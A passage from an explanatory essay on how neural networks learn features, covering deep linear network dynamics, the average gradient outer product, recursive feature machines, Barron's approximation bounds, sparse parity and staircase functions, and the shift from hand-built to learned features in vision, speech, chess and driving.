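When the data contain several useful patterns, networks tend to learn the strongest first. The clearest explanation comes from a two-layer network with no nonlinear functions, y = W₂W₁x. It can compute only what a single linear layer could, but it trains differently because its output depends on the product of the two weight matrices. Simon and colleagues credit Saxe and colleagues with solving this case in 2014.

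They broke the task down into modes, each linking a pattern in the inputs to a pattern in the outputs. For example, if the outputs are properties of living things, the difference between plants and animals affects many of them and gives a strong mode, while the difference between a robin and a canary gives a weak one. Let s be the strength of a mode in the data and a its current strength in the network. If the first layer passes on the mode with strength b and the second with strength c, then a = bc, and gradient descent with very small steps gives

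τ db/dt = c(s − a) and τ dc/dt = b(s − a)

where τ is a unit of time that depends on the learning rate. Each layer's rate of change contains the other layer's strength, just as the gradient for w₁ contained w₂ in the two-weight network. If b and c start equal, they remain equal, and the product rule gives

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

A mode with a tiny a grows slowly at first because each layer's gradient is scaled by the other layer's weight, and both weights are small. Growth speeds up as the weights increase, then levels off as a approaches s. Starting from a₀, the mode reaches half its final strength at time (τ/2s) × ln(s/a₀ − 1). With a₀ = 0.01, a mode with s = 3 takes about 0.95τ and a mode with s = 1 takes about 2.3τ.

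A one-layer model follows τ da/dt = s − a instead. Starting from zero, it learns half of each mode's strength in about 0.69τ, regardless of how strong the mode is. The table shows the share of each mode that each model has learned.

| Time | Two layers, s = 3 | Two layers, s = 1 | One layer, either mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5τ | 6% | 3% | 39% |
| 1τ | 57% | 7% | 63% |
| 1.5τ | 96% | 17% | 78% |
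| 2τ | 99.8% | 36% | 86% |
| 3τ | 100% | 80% | 95% |

By the time the two-layer network has nearly finished learning the strong mode, it has barely begun learning the weak one. Stopping training at that point would leave the network with little more than one feature. This could improve performance on new data if the weak mode is mostly noise, but reduce it if the weak mode is a real but subtle pattern.

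Smaller starting weights make the stages more distinct. When training starts from 0.0001, the half-strength times are about 1.7τ and 4.6τ, so the gap between them roughly doubles. A network that starts at exactly zero learns nothing. According to Simon and colleagues, greater depth, noisier batches and weight decay also strengthen the tendency to learn a few strong modes first.

The exact solution requires that the inputs be uncorrelated and have equal variance, and that the starting weights be aligned with the modes. Real networks also have nonlinear units. Turnbull, Ottlik and Simon (2026), in *A "feature ODE" describing the learning behavior of shallow MLPs*, tried similar equations on two-layer nonlinear networks. For a linear target, their equations reduce to the equation above with s = 1 and a rescaled unit of time. For a target such as z₁ + z₁z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are inputs, they predict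 that the loss falls in two steps. The second step corresponds to the product z₁z₂, the kind of feature that XOR requires.

The loss curves of real networks roughly followed these predictions. The agreement surprised Turnbull and colleagues because they had not derived their equations from the network by rigorous approximations. The equations also treat all hidden units alike. In the network trained on z₁ + z₁z₂, individual units clearly specialized, and the equations predicted the loss well without describing what any unit did. On some other targets, specialization mattered more and the predictions were worse.

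### Features as sensitivity to inputs

The preceding results cover simple targets and artificial data. *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2022) proposes a rule that describes the weights after training on real data. The rule uses derivatives with respect to the input, not the weights.

Let ∇f(x) be the list of derivatives of the model's output with respect to each input. A large entry means that a small change to that input changes the output a lot. The average gradient outer product, or AGOP, is the matrix

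AGOP = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

Each diagonal entry of the average gradient outer product is the output's average squared sensitivity to one input, and the other entries show which inputs act together. For f(x) = 3x₁ with an unused second input, the gradient is always (3, 0), so the matrix has a 9 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere.

The proposed rule, the neural feature ansatz, is that for each layer of a trained network

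WᵀW ∝ AGOP

where W contains the layer's weights and the derivatives are with respect to that layer's inputs. (An ansatz is a guess at the form of an answer, to be checked later.) The diagonal of WᵀW adds up the squares of all the weights attached to each input. The rule therefore says that a layer gives large weights to whatever the final output is most sensitive to.

The two-unit XOR network from the first section satisfies the rule exactly. Its hidden units have weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so every entry of WᵀW is 2. Its output is |x₁ + x₂| − 1, whose gradient is (1, 1) at one of the inputs that agree and (−1, −1) at the other. If we take the slope of ReLU at zero to be 0, the gradient is zero at the other two inputs, so every entry of the AGOP is 0.5. The function x₁x₂ gives the same four answers but changes differently between the four points, so its AGOP has ones on the diagonal and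 zeros elsewhere. An AGOP therefore describes how a particular model solves a task, not just the answers it gives.

A case with one training example shows where the rule might come from. If the first layer starts at zero, every gradient step adds a multiple of the input x to each unit's weights. The weights therefore remain multiples of x, and WᵀW is a multiple of xxᵀ. The gradient of the output with respect to the input is a combination of the units' weights, so it is also a multiple of x, and the AGOP is also a multiple of xxᵀ. Random starting weights add another term to WᵀW, so the match is no longer exact, and in lazy training this term dominates.

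Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested the rule on 121 small classification datasets, using networks with five hidden layers of 1,024 units. The median correlation between the two matrices was above 0.85. They started the first layer near zero and subtracted the starting weights before comparing, so the correlation measures what training added to the weights. In four networks that classified photographs of faces by attributes such as smiles or neckties, the first-layer correlation was at least 0.97.

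They also trained two networks to detect glasses, one with its first layer frozen at random values. Both fitted the training photographs equally well, but the fully trained network made significantly fewer mistakes on new ones. Its first-layer matrix, displayed as an image, showed the shape of a pair of glasses.

The AGOP can reveal features that people did not expect. A network trained to detect lipstick was right on 90.79% of test photographs, but its AGOP highlighted the eyes. When the researchers replaced everyone's lips with those of one person, accuracy fell by only 3.66%. Replacing the eyes reduced it by 27.22%. The network had learned a pattern that correlates with lipstick in these photographs, perhaps eye make-up.

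In another experiment, they trained a network on 500 photographs of aeroplanes and 53 of trucks, each with a small star in the corner whose colour showed which of the two it was. The network soon classified nearly all its training images correctly and about 80% of new ones. As training continued, the first layer gave more weight to the star's pixels, and test accuracy rose to 99.38%. This delayed improvement on new data is called grokking. Training accuracy barely reflected the continuing change in the features.

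Radhakrishnan and colleagues proved the rule only in special cases, such as a single gradient step from zero, or networks whose other layers are random, fixed and infinitely wide. Simon and colleagues call it "heuristic and inexact", though they find it very accurate for the most important directions in the first layer. Beaglehole, Súkeník and colleagues (2024), in *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse*, state it as a correlation close to 1 and link it to small starting weights.

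It also explains less about deeper layers than about the first. The first layer's inputs are pixels, so people can view the matrix as an image. In the third layer, the matrix shows which second-layer units matter, but someone still has to work out what those units respond to.

### Recursive feature machines

An AGOP exists for any model whose output has derivatives, including a kernel method. Radhakrishnan and colleagues used this to build a feature learner that needs no backpropagation, the recursive feature machine. It measures the distance between two inputs with a matrix M:

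distance² = (x − z)ᵀM(x − z)

M starts as the identity matrix, which makes this the ordinary distance. The algorithm then repeatedly fits a kernel method to the training data, using a similarity score that decreases with this distance, and replaces M with the AGOP of the fitted model. If the model is insensitive to an input, the new M shrinks that input's contribution to the distance. If M were the AGOP of f(x) = 3x₁, for instance, two examples that differ only in x₂ would be at distance zero, and the next model would treat them as identical.

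The first step solves a linear system directly and the second takes an average, so neither uses backpropagation or gradient descent. Yet on 12 face-classification tasks, the main direction in M had a correlation above 0.99 with the main direction in a neural network's first layer. An algorithm very different from backpropagation can therefore find much the same features.

On the 121 small datasets, the recursive feature machine had the best average accuracy of the methods in the comparison.

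| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Recursive feature machine | 85.37% |
| Same kernel with M fixed | 83.76% |
| Neural tangent kernel | 82.70% |
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | 81.96% |
| Neural network | 79.37% |

The machine took 40 minutes in total on all the datasets, compared with five hours for the neural networks. Radhakrishnan and colleagues argue that backpropagation is inefficient because it selects features early on, when the predictor that uses them is still poor. They hope their approach will eventually make large language models cheaper to train, but these experiments are far from achieving that.

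Learned features account for only a small part of the machine's lead. The same kernel with M fixed already beat the neural networks by 4.4 percentage points, and learning M added another 1.6. These datasets are tables with about 29 columns on average, and people had already chosen columns they expected to matter. Learning features helps less there than with raw pixels, although it generally helped more on the bigger datasets.

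The basic machine also learns only one layer of features. M can stretch the input space and combine inputs, but it cannot build features out of other features as a deep network does. Beaglehole and colleagues study a layered version, Deep RFM. At each layer, it fits a kernel method, multiplies the data by the square root of the AGOP, and passes the result through fixed random weights and a nonlinear function.

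Late in training, deep neural networks give training examples of the same class nearly identical features, an effect called neural collapse. Deep RFM produced the same effect after 18 layers on two standard image datasets, one of object photographs and one of handwritten digits. Beaglehole and colleagues found that the AGOP caused all of this effect in Deep RFM and that the random layers counteracted it.

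By 2026, researchers were using recursive feature machines to monitor and steer AI models, and had begun to analyse how the machines learn. *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (Cheng, Kiani and colleagues, 2026) solves a linear version and shows that it is equivalent to iteratively reweighted least squares, an older statistical method that fits a model repeatedly, changing the penalties each time.

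With unlimited data, the first update separates the relevant directions from the irrelevant ones, and later updates only adjust the weights of the relevant ones. For example, with a penalty of 0.5 and a smoothing constant of 0.0001, the first update reduces the weight of a relevant direction of strength 1 from 1 to 0.82 and the weight of an irrelevant direction from 1 to 0.1. Later updates reduce the first weight to about 0.71 and leave the second unchanged. With n examples and d inputs, the error in the learned matrix is on the order of √(d/n), and it does not accumulate across updates, even though they all reuse the same data.

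In the two-layer linear network, by contrast, gradient descent learns the modes one after another. Two algorithms can therefore end training with matching features even if they learned them in different ways.

*Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin, 2026) tested the machines on modular arithmetic. The task is to add two numbers from 0 to 60 and give the remainder after division by 61. After training on a random half of the 3,721 possible pairs, the machine eventually got all the others right. It fitted the training pairs long before it could answer new ones. This delay, called grokking, therefore does not depend on gradient descent.

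They then trained on every pair except the 61 in which both numbers are the same, such as 7 + 7. Accuracy on those 61 was 0%. The training set was symmetrical, because for every pair such as 3 + 8 it also contained the mirror image, 8 + 3. In one version of the experiment, removing a single randomly chosen pair from the training set raised test accuracy to 98%. Removing pairs together with their mirror images made no difference, however many they removed. The machine with a different kernel needed about 200 random removals to reach 91%.

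Tomàs and colleagues could explain the failure because they knew the symmetries of addition and could look for them in M. Someone who saw only the training data and the accuracy would have had little reason to expect that removing one of the 3,660 examples would change which features the machine learned.

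## Why learned features need fewer units and examples than fixed ones

A network that learns its features loses the linear model's guarantee of a single best solution, but it may need far fewer units to represent a function and far fewer examples to identify it. This helps little if gradient descent can't find the right weights. For some functions, gradient descent needs billions of examples even though forty are enough to determine the function.

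### How many units a function needs

Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved the best-known result about units. His networks have one hidden layer of n sigmoidal units, each of which goes from 0 to 1 along one direction of the input. To measure how complicated a function f is, he writes it as a sum of waves. Each wave has a frequency vector ω, which gives its direction and how fast it oscillates, and a size |f̂(ω)|. The complexity of the function is then

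C_f = ∫ |ω| |f̂(ω)| dω

so a fast wave adds more than a slow wave of the same size. Researchers now call C_f the Barron norm. If it is finite, then for every n there is a network with n hidden units for which

average squared error ≤ (2RC_f)² / n

The average is over any probability distribution of inputs within a distance R of the origin.

Barron shows that f is, up to a constant and a scale factor, an average over infinitely many sigmoidal units. The average of n randomly sampled units approximates this full average with an expected squared error that shrinks like 1/n, just as a poll becomes more accurate with more respondents. At least one sample must have an error no larger than the expected one. The distribution to sample from depends on f, so the units adapt to the target.

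Barron also proved a limit for features that are fixed in advance, with only their weights adjustable. Any n fixed features approximate some function in the class with a squared error of at least a constant times n^(−2/d), where d is the number of inputs. With 20 inputs the exponent is −0.1, so reducing this error a hundredfold takes 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ times as many fixed features, but only 100 times as many adapted units. Each adapted unit has 22 adjustable numbers and each fixed feature has one, but a factor of 22 is small compared with the difference between these ratios.

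Fixed features do badly because there are too many directions to cover. In 20 dimensions, there are about 30 million cosine waves whose whole-number frequencies add up to 10 or less. These waves are uncorrelated with one another, so for any 2n of them, weighted sums of n fixed features can capture at most half of a wave's squared size on average. They must therefore miss at least half of at least one wave. An adapted unit can point in the direction of whichever wave the target contains.

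The theorem guarantees that a small network is enough only when C_f is small. C_f can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, and the guarantee then requires an exponentially large n. Barron lists many functions for which C_f grows slowly. For the function that compares two d-digit binary numbers, for example, it grows at most like d². A very simple network can also compute the majority function, which outputs 1 when at least half of its binary inputs are 1, even though this function falls outside the class for which Barron gets useful bounds.

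The limit on fixed features also describes the worst case over a whole class of functions. Someone who knows the target function can choose fixed features that do much better, as x₁x₂ did for XOR.

The theorem shows only that good weights exist. Barron notes that adding and adjusting one unit at a time achieves the same 1/n rate, but he knew of no algorithm proven to find accurate networks in time polynomial in the number of inputs.

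### How many examples training needs

More units reduce the error of the best possible network, but they also leave more weights to estimate from the data. With N training examples, the total error is at most a constant times

C_f²/n + (nd/N) log N

Barron's *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks* showed that choosing n to minimize this bound makes it proportional to C_f √((d/N) log N). Halving the bound therefore takes a little over four times as many examples, whatever the number of inputs. This result again assumes that training finds the best-fitting weights.

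To study actual training, theorists often extend the single-direction targets of the previous section to a few directions:

f(x) = g(u₁ · x, …, u_r · x)

Here x contains d numbers, r is much smaller than d, and g is a polynomial of degree p. The learner isn't given the directions u₁ to u_r.

Many kernels treat all directions alike, so they cannot favour the relevant ones. To learn a polynomial of degree p, they need enough data to fit any such polynomial in all d inputs, which has about d^p coefficients. In *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020) proved that if the inputs vary equally in all directions and the number of examples is well above d² but well below d³, such a kernel learns the part of the target with degree 2 or less and almost nothing of the rest. Their analysis also covers the neural tangent kernels of fully connected networks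 of any depth, so lazy training has the same limitation.

Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, proved that a two-layer ReLU network can learn such targets from about d²r + dr^p examples. With 1,000 inputs, three relevant directions and degree 4, that is about 3 million, compared with 10¹² for the kernel. (These figures ignore constants and logarithms.)

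Most of the 3 million examples are used to find the directions. If a second target uses the same three directions, retraining only the output weights takes on the order of r^p = 81 examples, however many inputs there are.

The proof assumes normally distributed inputs and a simplified form of training. The training first fits a linear function to the labels and subtracts it from them. It then takes one large gradient step on the hidden weights, chooses new random biases, and from then on trains only the output weights, with weight decay.

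The target x₁x₂ shows how a single step can find the right inputs. If a hidden unit starts with small random weights w₁, w₂, …, w_d, the step changes them by approximately a multiple of

(w₂, w₁, 0, …, 0)

The weights on the 998 irrelevant inputs barely change. More generally, the change to the weight vector w is approximately a multiple of Hw, where H is the average Hessian, the target's matrix of second derivatives averaged over the inputs. Hw always lies in the space spanned by the relevant directions.

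The same example explains the d² in the bound. Each random weight is about 1/√d in size, so the length of the useful change is also about 1/√d. The random error from a limited sample has a length of about √(d/n), where n is now the number of examples. The useful change is larger than the error only when n is greater than about d².

For this to work, the target must curve, on average, along every relevant direction. The polynomial z³ − 3z, with z = u · x, fails this condition because its average slope and average curvature are both zero when z is standard normal. Damian and colleagues proved that polynomials of this kind are hard for any method that learns only from noisy averages of the label multiplied by functions of the input. Gradient descent on squared error is roughly such a method. They estimate that it would need at least d^(p/2) examples to learn such a polynomial of degree p in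 d inputs. For degree 8 and 1,000 inputs, that is 10¹² examples, even though only one direction matters. They call this estimate heuristic because their proof allows worst-case noise, while real sampling noise is random.

Gradient descent also doesn't use all the information in the examples. Damian and colleagues describe an algorithm by Chen and Meka that needs a number of examples proportional to d, although the constant probably grows exponentially with r. The algorithm begins with a special calculation to estimate the directions and isn't a form of gradient descent.

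### Sparse parity and staircases

Sparse parity is an extreme example of a function that is easy to represent but hard for gradient descent to find. In this extension of XOR, each input is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the label is the product of k of the inputs. A network with k ReLU units can compute the label, because the product depends only on how many of those k inputs are −1.

With 100 inputs and k = 6, there are about 1.2 billion possible sets of six inputs. Each example rules out about half of the wrong sets, so 40 examples nearly always leave only the right one. With a few more than 100 examples, a computer can find that set quickly by solving a system of linear equations in binary arithmetic.

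The gradient contains almost no information about which inputs matter. The label is uncorrelated with each input and with every product of inputs except the product of the six relevant ones. The gradient for a relevant weight therefore depends on the correlation between the hidden unit's on-off pattern and the product of the other five relevant inputs, measured as an average over examples. If the unit starts with weights of equal size and random sign, this average is only about 0.00001. Its random error over n examples is about 1/√n, so detecting the signal takes billions of examples. In general, the number of examples needed grows roughly like d^(k−1). The kernel needs about d^k, so learning the features saves little here.

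Small changes to the task make it much easier. Suppose each input is +1 with probability 0.75, so its average is 0.5. The average of the label times a relevant input is now 0.5⁵, or about 0.031, while for an irrelevant input it is 0.5⁷, or about 0.008. About 100,000 examples are enough to see the difference.

Adding simpler terms to the target also helps. *The merged-staircase property* (2022) considers functions of a few ±1 inputs. Any such function is a weighted sum of products of those inputs. It has the property if some ordering of its products introduces at most one new input per product. For example, x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has the property, but x₁x₂x₃ alone does not.

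The function y = x₁ + x₁x₂ shows why. At first, y is correlated with x₁ but not with x₂. Once a hidden unit has learned to be active mainly when x₁ = +1, its gradient averages mostly over those examples, and among them y is correlated with x₂. Learning each term therefore lets the network detect the next input's correlation with y. The last term of a six-term staircase is the same product of six inputs as in the parity problem, but the network can learn it step by step.

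*The merged-staircase property* shows that the condition is necessary and nearly sufficient for learning from a number of examples proportional to d. The result applies to very wide two-layer networks in the rich regime, trained on new examples at every step.

### Hierarchies of labels

Extra labels can help a learner in the same way as the lower steps of a staircase. In the parity problem, suppose each example came with labels for x₁x₂, x₃x₄ and x₅x₆ as well as for the product of all six inputs. The first three labels depend on two inputs each, and the last is the product of the other three, so every label is a simple function of the inputs or of labels already learned.

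*Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (Daniely, January 2026) proved that deep residual networks can learn hierarchies of this kind with any number of levels. Each label at the lowest level is the sign of a polynomial of limited degree in the inputs, and each label at a higher level is the sign of such a polynomial in the labels below. The learning algorithm isn't given each label's level. The number of examples, the network size and the training time grow only polynomially with the number of inputs and labels, if the degree is fixed and the coefficients are not too large.

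Training proceeds one block of the network at a time. Each block has random inner weights that never change, so training its outer weights is as easy as fitting a linear classifier. The first block learns the lowest labels, and further blocks push correct predictions closer to +1 or −1. In the proof, they can do this by approximating 1.5z − 0.5z³. Applying this function three times turns a prediction of 0.5 into 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. When the predictions are accurate enough, the next block can use them to learn the labels one level up.

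Earlier results of this type covered only functions that shallow or logarithmic-depth networks could compute. Daniely's hierarchies include functions that need many more successive steps.

However, the theorem requires every training example to have all its correct labels. A photograph of a dog would need the labels "dog" and "animal", plus labels for simpler things such as curved lines and dark regions. Daniely acknowledges that real examples usually have only one label, and that nobody has proved that gradient descent on neural networks works for his hierarchies in that case.

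The training method also differs from the end-to-end training it is meant to help explain, because the blocks learn separately and their inner weights stay random. Daniely expects joint training to work better but hasn't analysed it. His bounds are polynomial but enormous. With 1,000 labels and degree-2 polynomials, the required number of examples includes a factor of 10¹⁵.

The features in this construction should be unusually easy to interpret because people supplied the intermediate concepts. Apart from a rotation, the numbers that each block passes to the next are predictions of labels that people have already named. Daniely describes his approach as a middle ground between explicit programming and learning only from inputs and outputs.

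### When the advantage disappears

Barron's comparison shows an advantage for adapted units only when there are at least three inputs. With two inputs, his lower limit on the error of fixed features is also proportional to 1/n, so fixed features might do just as well. Learned features need fewer examples only if the target has some special structure. An arbitrary polynomial of degree p in d inputs has about d^p separate coefficients, so any method needs about d^p examples to learn it.

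Kernels can also do well if the inputs already vary most in the directions that matter. Suppose d₀ directions are relevant, and the inputs' variance along each of them is s² times their variance along any other direction. Ghorbani and colleagues proved that the kernel then behaves as if the number of inputs were

d_eff = max(d₀, d/s²)

The table shows the effect for 1,024 inputs, 16 relevant directions and a polynomial of degree 4. The last column, d_eff⁴, gives the order of magnitude of the number of examples the kernel needs.

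| Variance ratio s² | Effective number of inputs | Examples for the kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 1.1 trillion |
| 4 | 256 | 4.3 billion |
| 16 | 64 | 17 million |
| 64 | 16 | 66,000 |

At a variance ratio of 64, the kernel does as well as it would if the 16 directions to use were specified in advance. In simulations with these numbers of inputs and directions, Ghorbani and colleagues found that a network with 4,096 hidden units had a much lower test error than the neural tangent kernel. The kernel's error rose quickly as the variance ratio fell. The network's error also rose, though more slowly, and the researchers could not fully explain why.

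### Evidence from natural data

Ghorbani and colleagues tested this explanation on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. On the original pictures, kernels were about as accurate as a two-layer network. Their theory can explain this if broad shapes mostly determine the labels and also account for most of the differences between pictures, because the inputs then already vary most in the directions useful for predicting the labels.

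They then added noise to the fine detail of the training and test pictures, which made the useful directions stand out less. The kernels' accuracy fell rapidly, and the network's more slowly. In another experiment, they replaced the broad shapes with random noise and left the fine detail intact, so the useful information lay in directions with little variance. The kernel's accuracy again fell much faster than the networks', both on the clothing pictures and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

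These experiments support the theory's qualitative predictions, but they don't measure how many directions matter in natural images. Ghorbani and colleagues expect the real structure to be more complicated than a few fixed directions. Kernels can also fall behind networks on unaltered photographs. Damian and colleagues cite a study in which a kernel was more than 20% less accurate on CIFAR-10 than a well-tuned deep network.

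Simon and colleagues include targets that depend on only a few directions in the input among the cases theorists can solve, but say that real data distributions "have defied simple characterization". Researchers often assume that natural data lie close to a low-dimensional curved surface. In *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026) point out that networks also succeed where this assumption doesn't apply. In modular addition, for example, the inputs are discrete and don't lie on any continuous surface.

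In such cases, Walker and colleagues find a different simple structure, one in the trained model itself. Near each training example, the model's output tends to change only along the direction of that example. They prove this is the best solution when the examples are too sparse to reveal any structure connecting them and the size of the model's derivatives is limited. Their theorems describe the trained model but give no estimate of how many examples it needs.

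Daniely hypothesizes that people create hierarchies whenever they label things in detail, and that the internet contains so many implicit labels, from very simple to very complex, that large language models can learn from them step by step. He has not tested this on real data. He adds that if someone found an explicit hierarchy, it could also serve as an interpretation of the trained model.

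## What happened when hand-built features were replaced

Since about 2010, learned features have largely replaced hand-built ones in image recognition, speech recognition and chess, and have replaced many of them in self-driving cars. Performance in the first three improved a great deal, but engineers usually introduced more data, faster chips and new network designs at the same time, so learned features account for only part of the improvement.

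### Vision

Before 2012, the best image classifiers relied on descriptors, which are lists of numbers that summarise small patches of an image. The most popular descriptor, SIFT, divides a patch into a 4 by 4 grid of cells and records how strongly the brightness of each cell changes in eight directions, which gives 128 numbers. HOG applies the same idea to a grid covering a whole object.

An image contains thousands of patches, so engineers had to combine their descriptors into one list of fixed length. Chatfield, Simonyan and colleagues (2014), in *Return of the Devil in the Details*, describe one of the strongest versions of this pipeline:

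1. Compute SIFT descriptors every three pixels at seven scales, and compress each one from 128 numbers to 80.
2. Fit a mixture of 256 Gaussians to descriptors from the training images.
3. For each image, record how its descriptors differ from the centre and spread of each Gaussian. This gives 2 × 256 × 80 = 40,960 numbers, called a Fisher vector.
4. Do this for eight regions (the whole image, three strips and four quarters), and train a linear classifier on the resulting 327,680 numbers.

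The labels affect only the linear classifier, so training on more labelled photographs will not change the descriptors, even if they miss whatever distinguishes a Samoyed from a wolf.

These features are also hard to interpret, even though people designed them. Each of the 327,680 numbers has an exact definition, such as the average deviation from the 40th Gaussian along the 12th compressed dimension in the lower left quarter of the image, but that definition doesn't correspond to a part of an object such as an ear or a wheel.

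The main test of such systems was an annual competition on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Competitors trained their programs on about 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses per test image, and its top-5 error was the share of images for which all five were wrong. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the 2010 winner combined SIFT with another hand-built descriptor, and the 2012 runner-up used Fisher vectors with linear classifiers.

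The 2012 winner was a neural network, now known as AlexNet, that took in the colour values of the pixels. It had five convolutional layers, three ordinary layers and 60 million parameters (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*). A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image, so it can detect the same kind of edge anywhere. AlexNet's top-5 error was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

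The winning entry averaged seven networks, two of which had trained on additional ImageNet pictures. Five networks without the extra pictures had an error rate of 16.4%, and a single network had 18.2%. A single network trained only on the competition's images would therefore still have led by about 8 percentage points instead of 11. Krizhevsky and colleagues also relied on fast graphics chips, enlarged the training set with cropped, mirrored and recoloured copies of the images, and used dropout, which randomly switches off hidden units during training to reduce overfitting.

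Chatfield and colleagues separated some of these factors. They trained the same kind of linear classifier on Fisher vectors and on the output of a network's last hidden layer. They used about 10,000 photographs of 20 kinds of object, half of them for training. They measured performance by mean average precision, which is high when the photographs that contain an object rank above those that don't.

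| Features | Numbers per image | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher vector | 84,000 | 65.4 |
| Fisher vector, with cropped and mirrored copies | 84,000 | 68.0 |
| Network | 4,096 | 77.0 |
| Network, with cropped and mirrored copies | 4,096 | 79.9 |
| The same, trained on greyscale images | 4,096 | 77.0 |
| The same in colour, with a smaller last hidden layer | 128 | 78.6 |

The extra copies of the images raised both methods' scores by about 3 points. Colour, which SIFT ignores, accounts for about 3 points of the network's lead. On greyscale images, the network still leads by about 9 points.

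However, the network had already learned its features from the 1.2 million labelled ImageNet photographs, while the Fisher vectors came from the small dataset alone. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of learned features and extra labels. I think this partly favours learned features, since a fixed descriptor can't improve with those labels.

Errors on ImageNet kept falling after the switch to learned features. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) lists winning error rates of 6.7% in 2014, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, compared with about 5% for a trained person. Like AlexNet, all these winners learned their features, so their gains over it came from other changes, including better network designs by people. For example, the 2015 winner was the first in the competition to use residual connections.

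### Speech

Speech recognition researchers replaced hand-built knowledge in stages. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), an essay by a leading reinforcement learning researcher, describes a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Some entrants built knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract into their systems, but statistical systems that used hidden Markov models did better.

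A hidden Markov model represents speech as a sequence of hidden states, such as the beginning, middle and end of each sound, with a probability for every move from one state to the next. In the systems that became standard, engineers cut the recording into overlapping slices, about 100 per second, and turned each slice into a few dozen numbers describing its frequencies. A Gaussian mixture for each state gave the probability of those numbers given that state. The program then searched for the most probable sentence, using a pronunciation dictionary and a separate model of which words tend to follow each other.

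People designed the frequency features and the states, and the data determined the probabilities and the shapes of the Gaussians. People also assumed that the slices are independent once the states are known. This is false because neighbouring slices overlap and come from the same speaker. Naive Bayes spam filters make a similar false assumption about the words in an email.

Around 2010, engineers began to replace the Gaussian mixtures with deep networks while keeping the rest of the system. The network takes several neighbouring slices as input and outputs the probability of each state. The hidden Markov model uses the reverse, the probability of the slice given the state, so engineers divide the network's output by how common the state is. Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.6 to a state that makes up 30% of the training data and 0.1 to a state that makes up 1%. The results are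 2 and 10, so the slice is better evidence for the rare state.

End-to-end recognizers do without the hand-designed states and the dictionary. In one common method, the network produces a letter or a blank for every slice, and the program merges repeated letters and then deletes the blanks. With four slices, seven outputs spell "cat": "ccat", "caat", "catt", and "cat" with a blank in any of four positions. Training increases the total probability of all seven. Nobody has to mark where each letter begins, and one loss trains every layer. But many of these recognizers still start from hand-designed frequency features rather than the raw sound wave.

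Sutton calls the deep-learning systems "dramatically better" but gives no error rates. He also says they used more computation and huge training sets, so we can't tell from his account how much of the improvement came from the features.

### Chess

The effect of learned features is easier to isolate in a chess program. The program searches through possible moves and scores the resulting positions with an evaluation function, so programmers can replace that function without changing the search.

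Stockfish, a free chess program and one of the strongest in the world, used to have an evaluation function built from concepts such as king safety. Experts wrote the formulas and tuned them over many test games. Stockfish 12 introduced a neural network called NNUE, a design from shogi (Japanese chess). The network's inputs are basic facts such as which piece stands on which square. A move changes only a few of these, so the program can update the first layer's sums instead of recomputing them from scratch, and the network is fast enough to run at every position in a search.

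The old evaluation is about 250 Elo points weaker than the network, according to the Stockfish wiki, which a Lichess post quotes. A player rated 250 points above an opponent should score about 81% against them. According to the same wiki, the network learned from the scores that moderate-depth searches had given to millions of positions. The first of these networks used scores from searches with the old evaluation, so some of the experts' knowledge reached them indirectly.

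The Stockfish developers kept the old evaluation code for five releases, hoping it would provide useful inputs for the network or the search. *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux* (2023), which explains why they deleted it, says that this hope "did not materialize". By then the old evaluation made up about a quarter of the code and hardly affected the program's strength. They reported a gain of up to 27 Elo points for version 16.1, the first release without it, but that release also had an improved network and a second, faster one.

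In a forum thread, *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, one user objected to the deletion. He accepted that the old function was weaker, but wrote that its elements were "mappable" to the ideas in traditional strategy books, so people could learn from it or adapt it to their own level. A player could see how much of the old function's score came from king safety, but the network's score has no such breakdown by concept. The change that made Stockfish about 250 points stronger therefore also made it harder to learn from.

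### Driving

In a modular driving system, one module identifies objects, others predict where those objects will go and plan a path, and a final module controls the steering and brakes. People decide what each module passes to the next. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) points out that an object detector that passes on only a box and a label discards context that might help the planner. Errors also spread from one module to the next, so a misread traffic light can lead to a bad path and a collision.

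An end-to-end driving system learns a single function that maps sensor data to driving decisions. The idea goes back at least to ALVINN, a 1989 network that steered a vehicle along roads. Kapse describes its inputs as a camera image of 30 by 32 points, a laser range image of 8 by 32 and one feedback unit. These fed 29 hidden units, which fed 46 output units, and the network had about 37,000 weights.

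Tesla is the best-known company pursuing this approach today. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its work on AI, explained why in an October 2025 post, which qwagrox quotes in *Introduction*. He argued that human values are easier to learn from data than to write down as rules, and that the boundaries between perception, prediction and planning are unclear. In an end-to-end system, the gradient flows through all these stages, so the early layers can learn to pass on whatever the later ones need. He conceded that modular systems "may be easier to develop and debug in the beginning".

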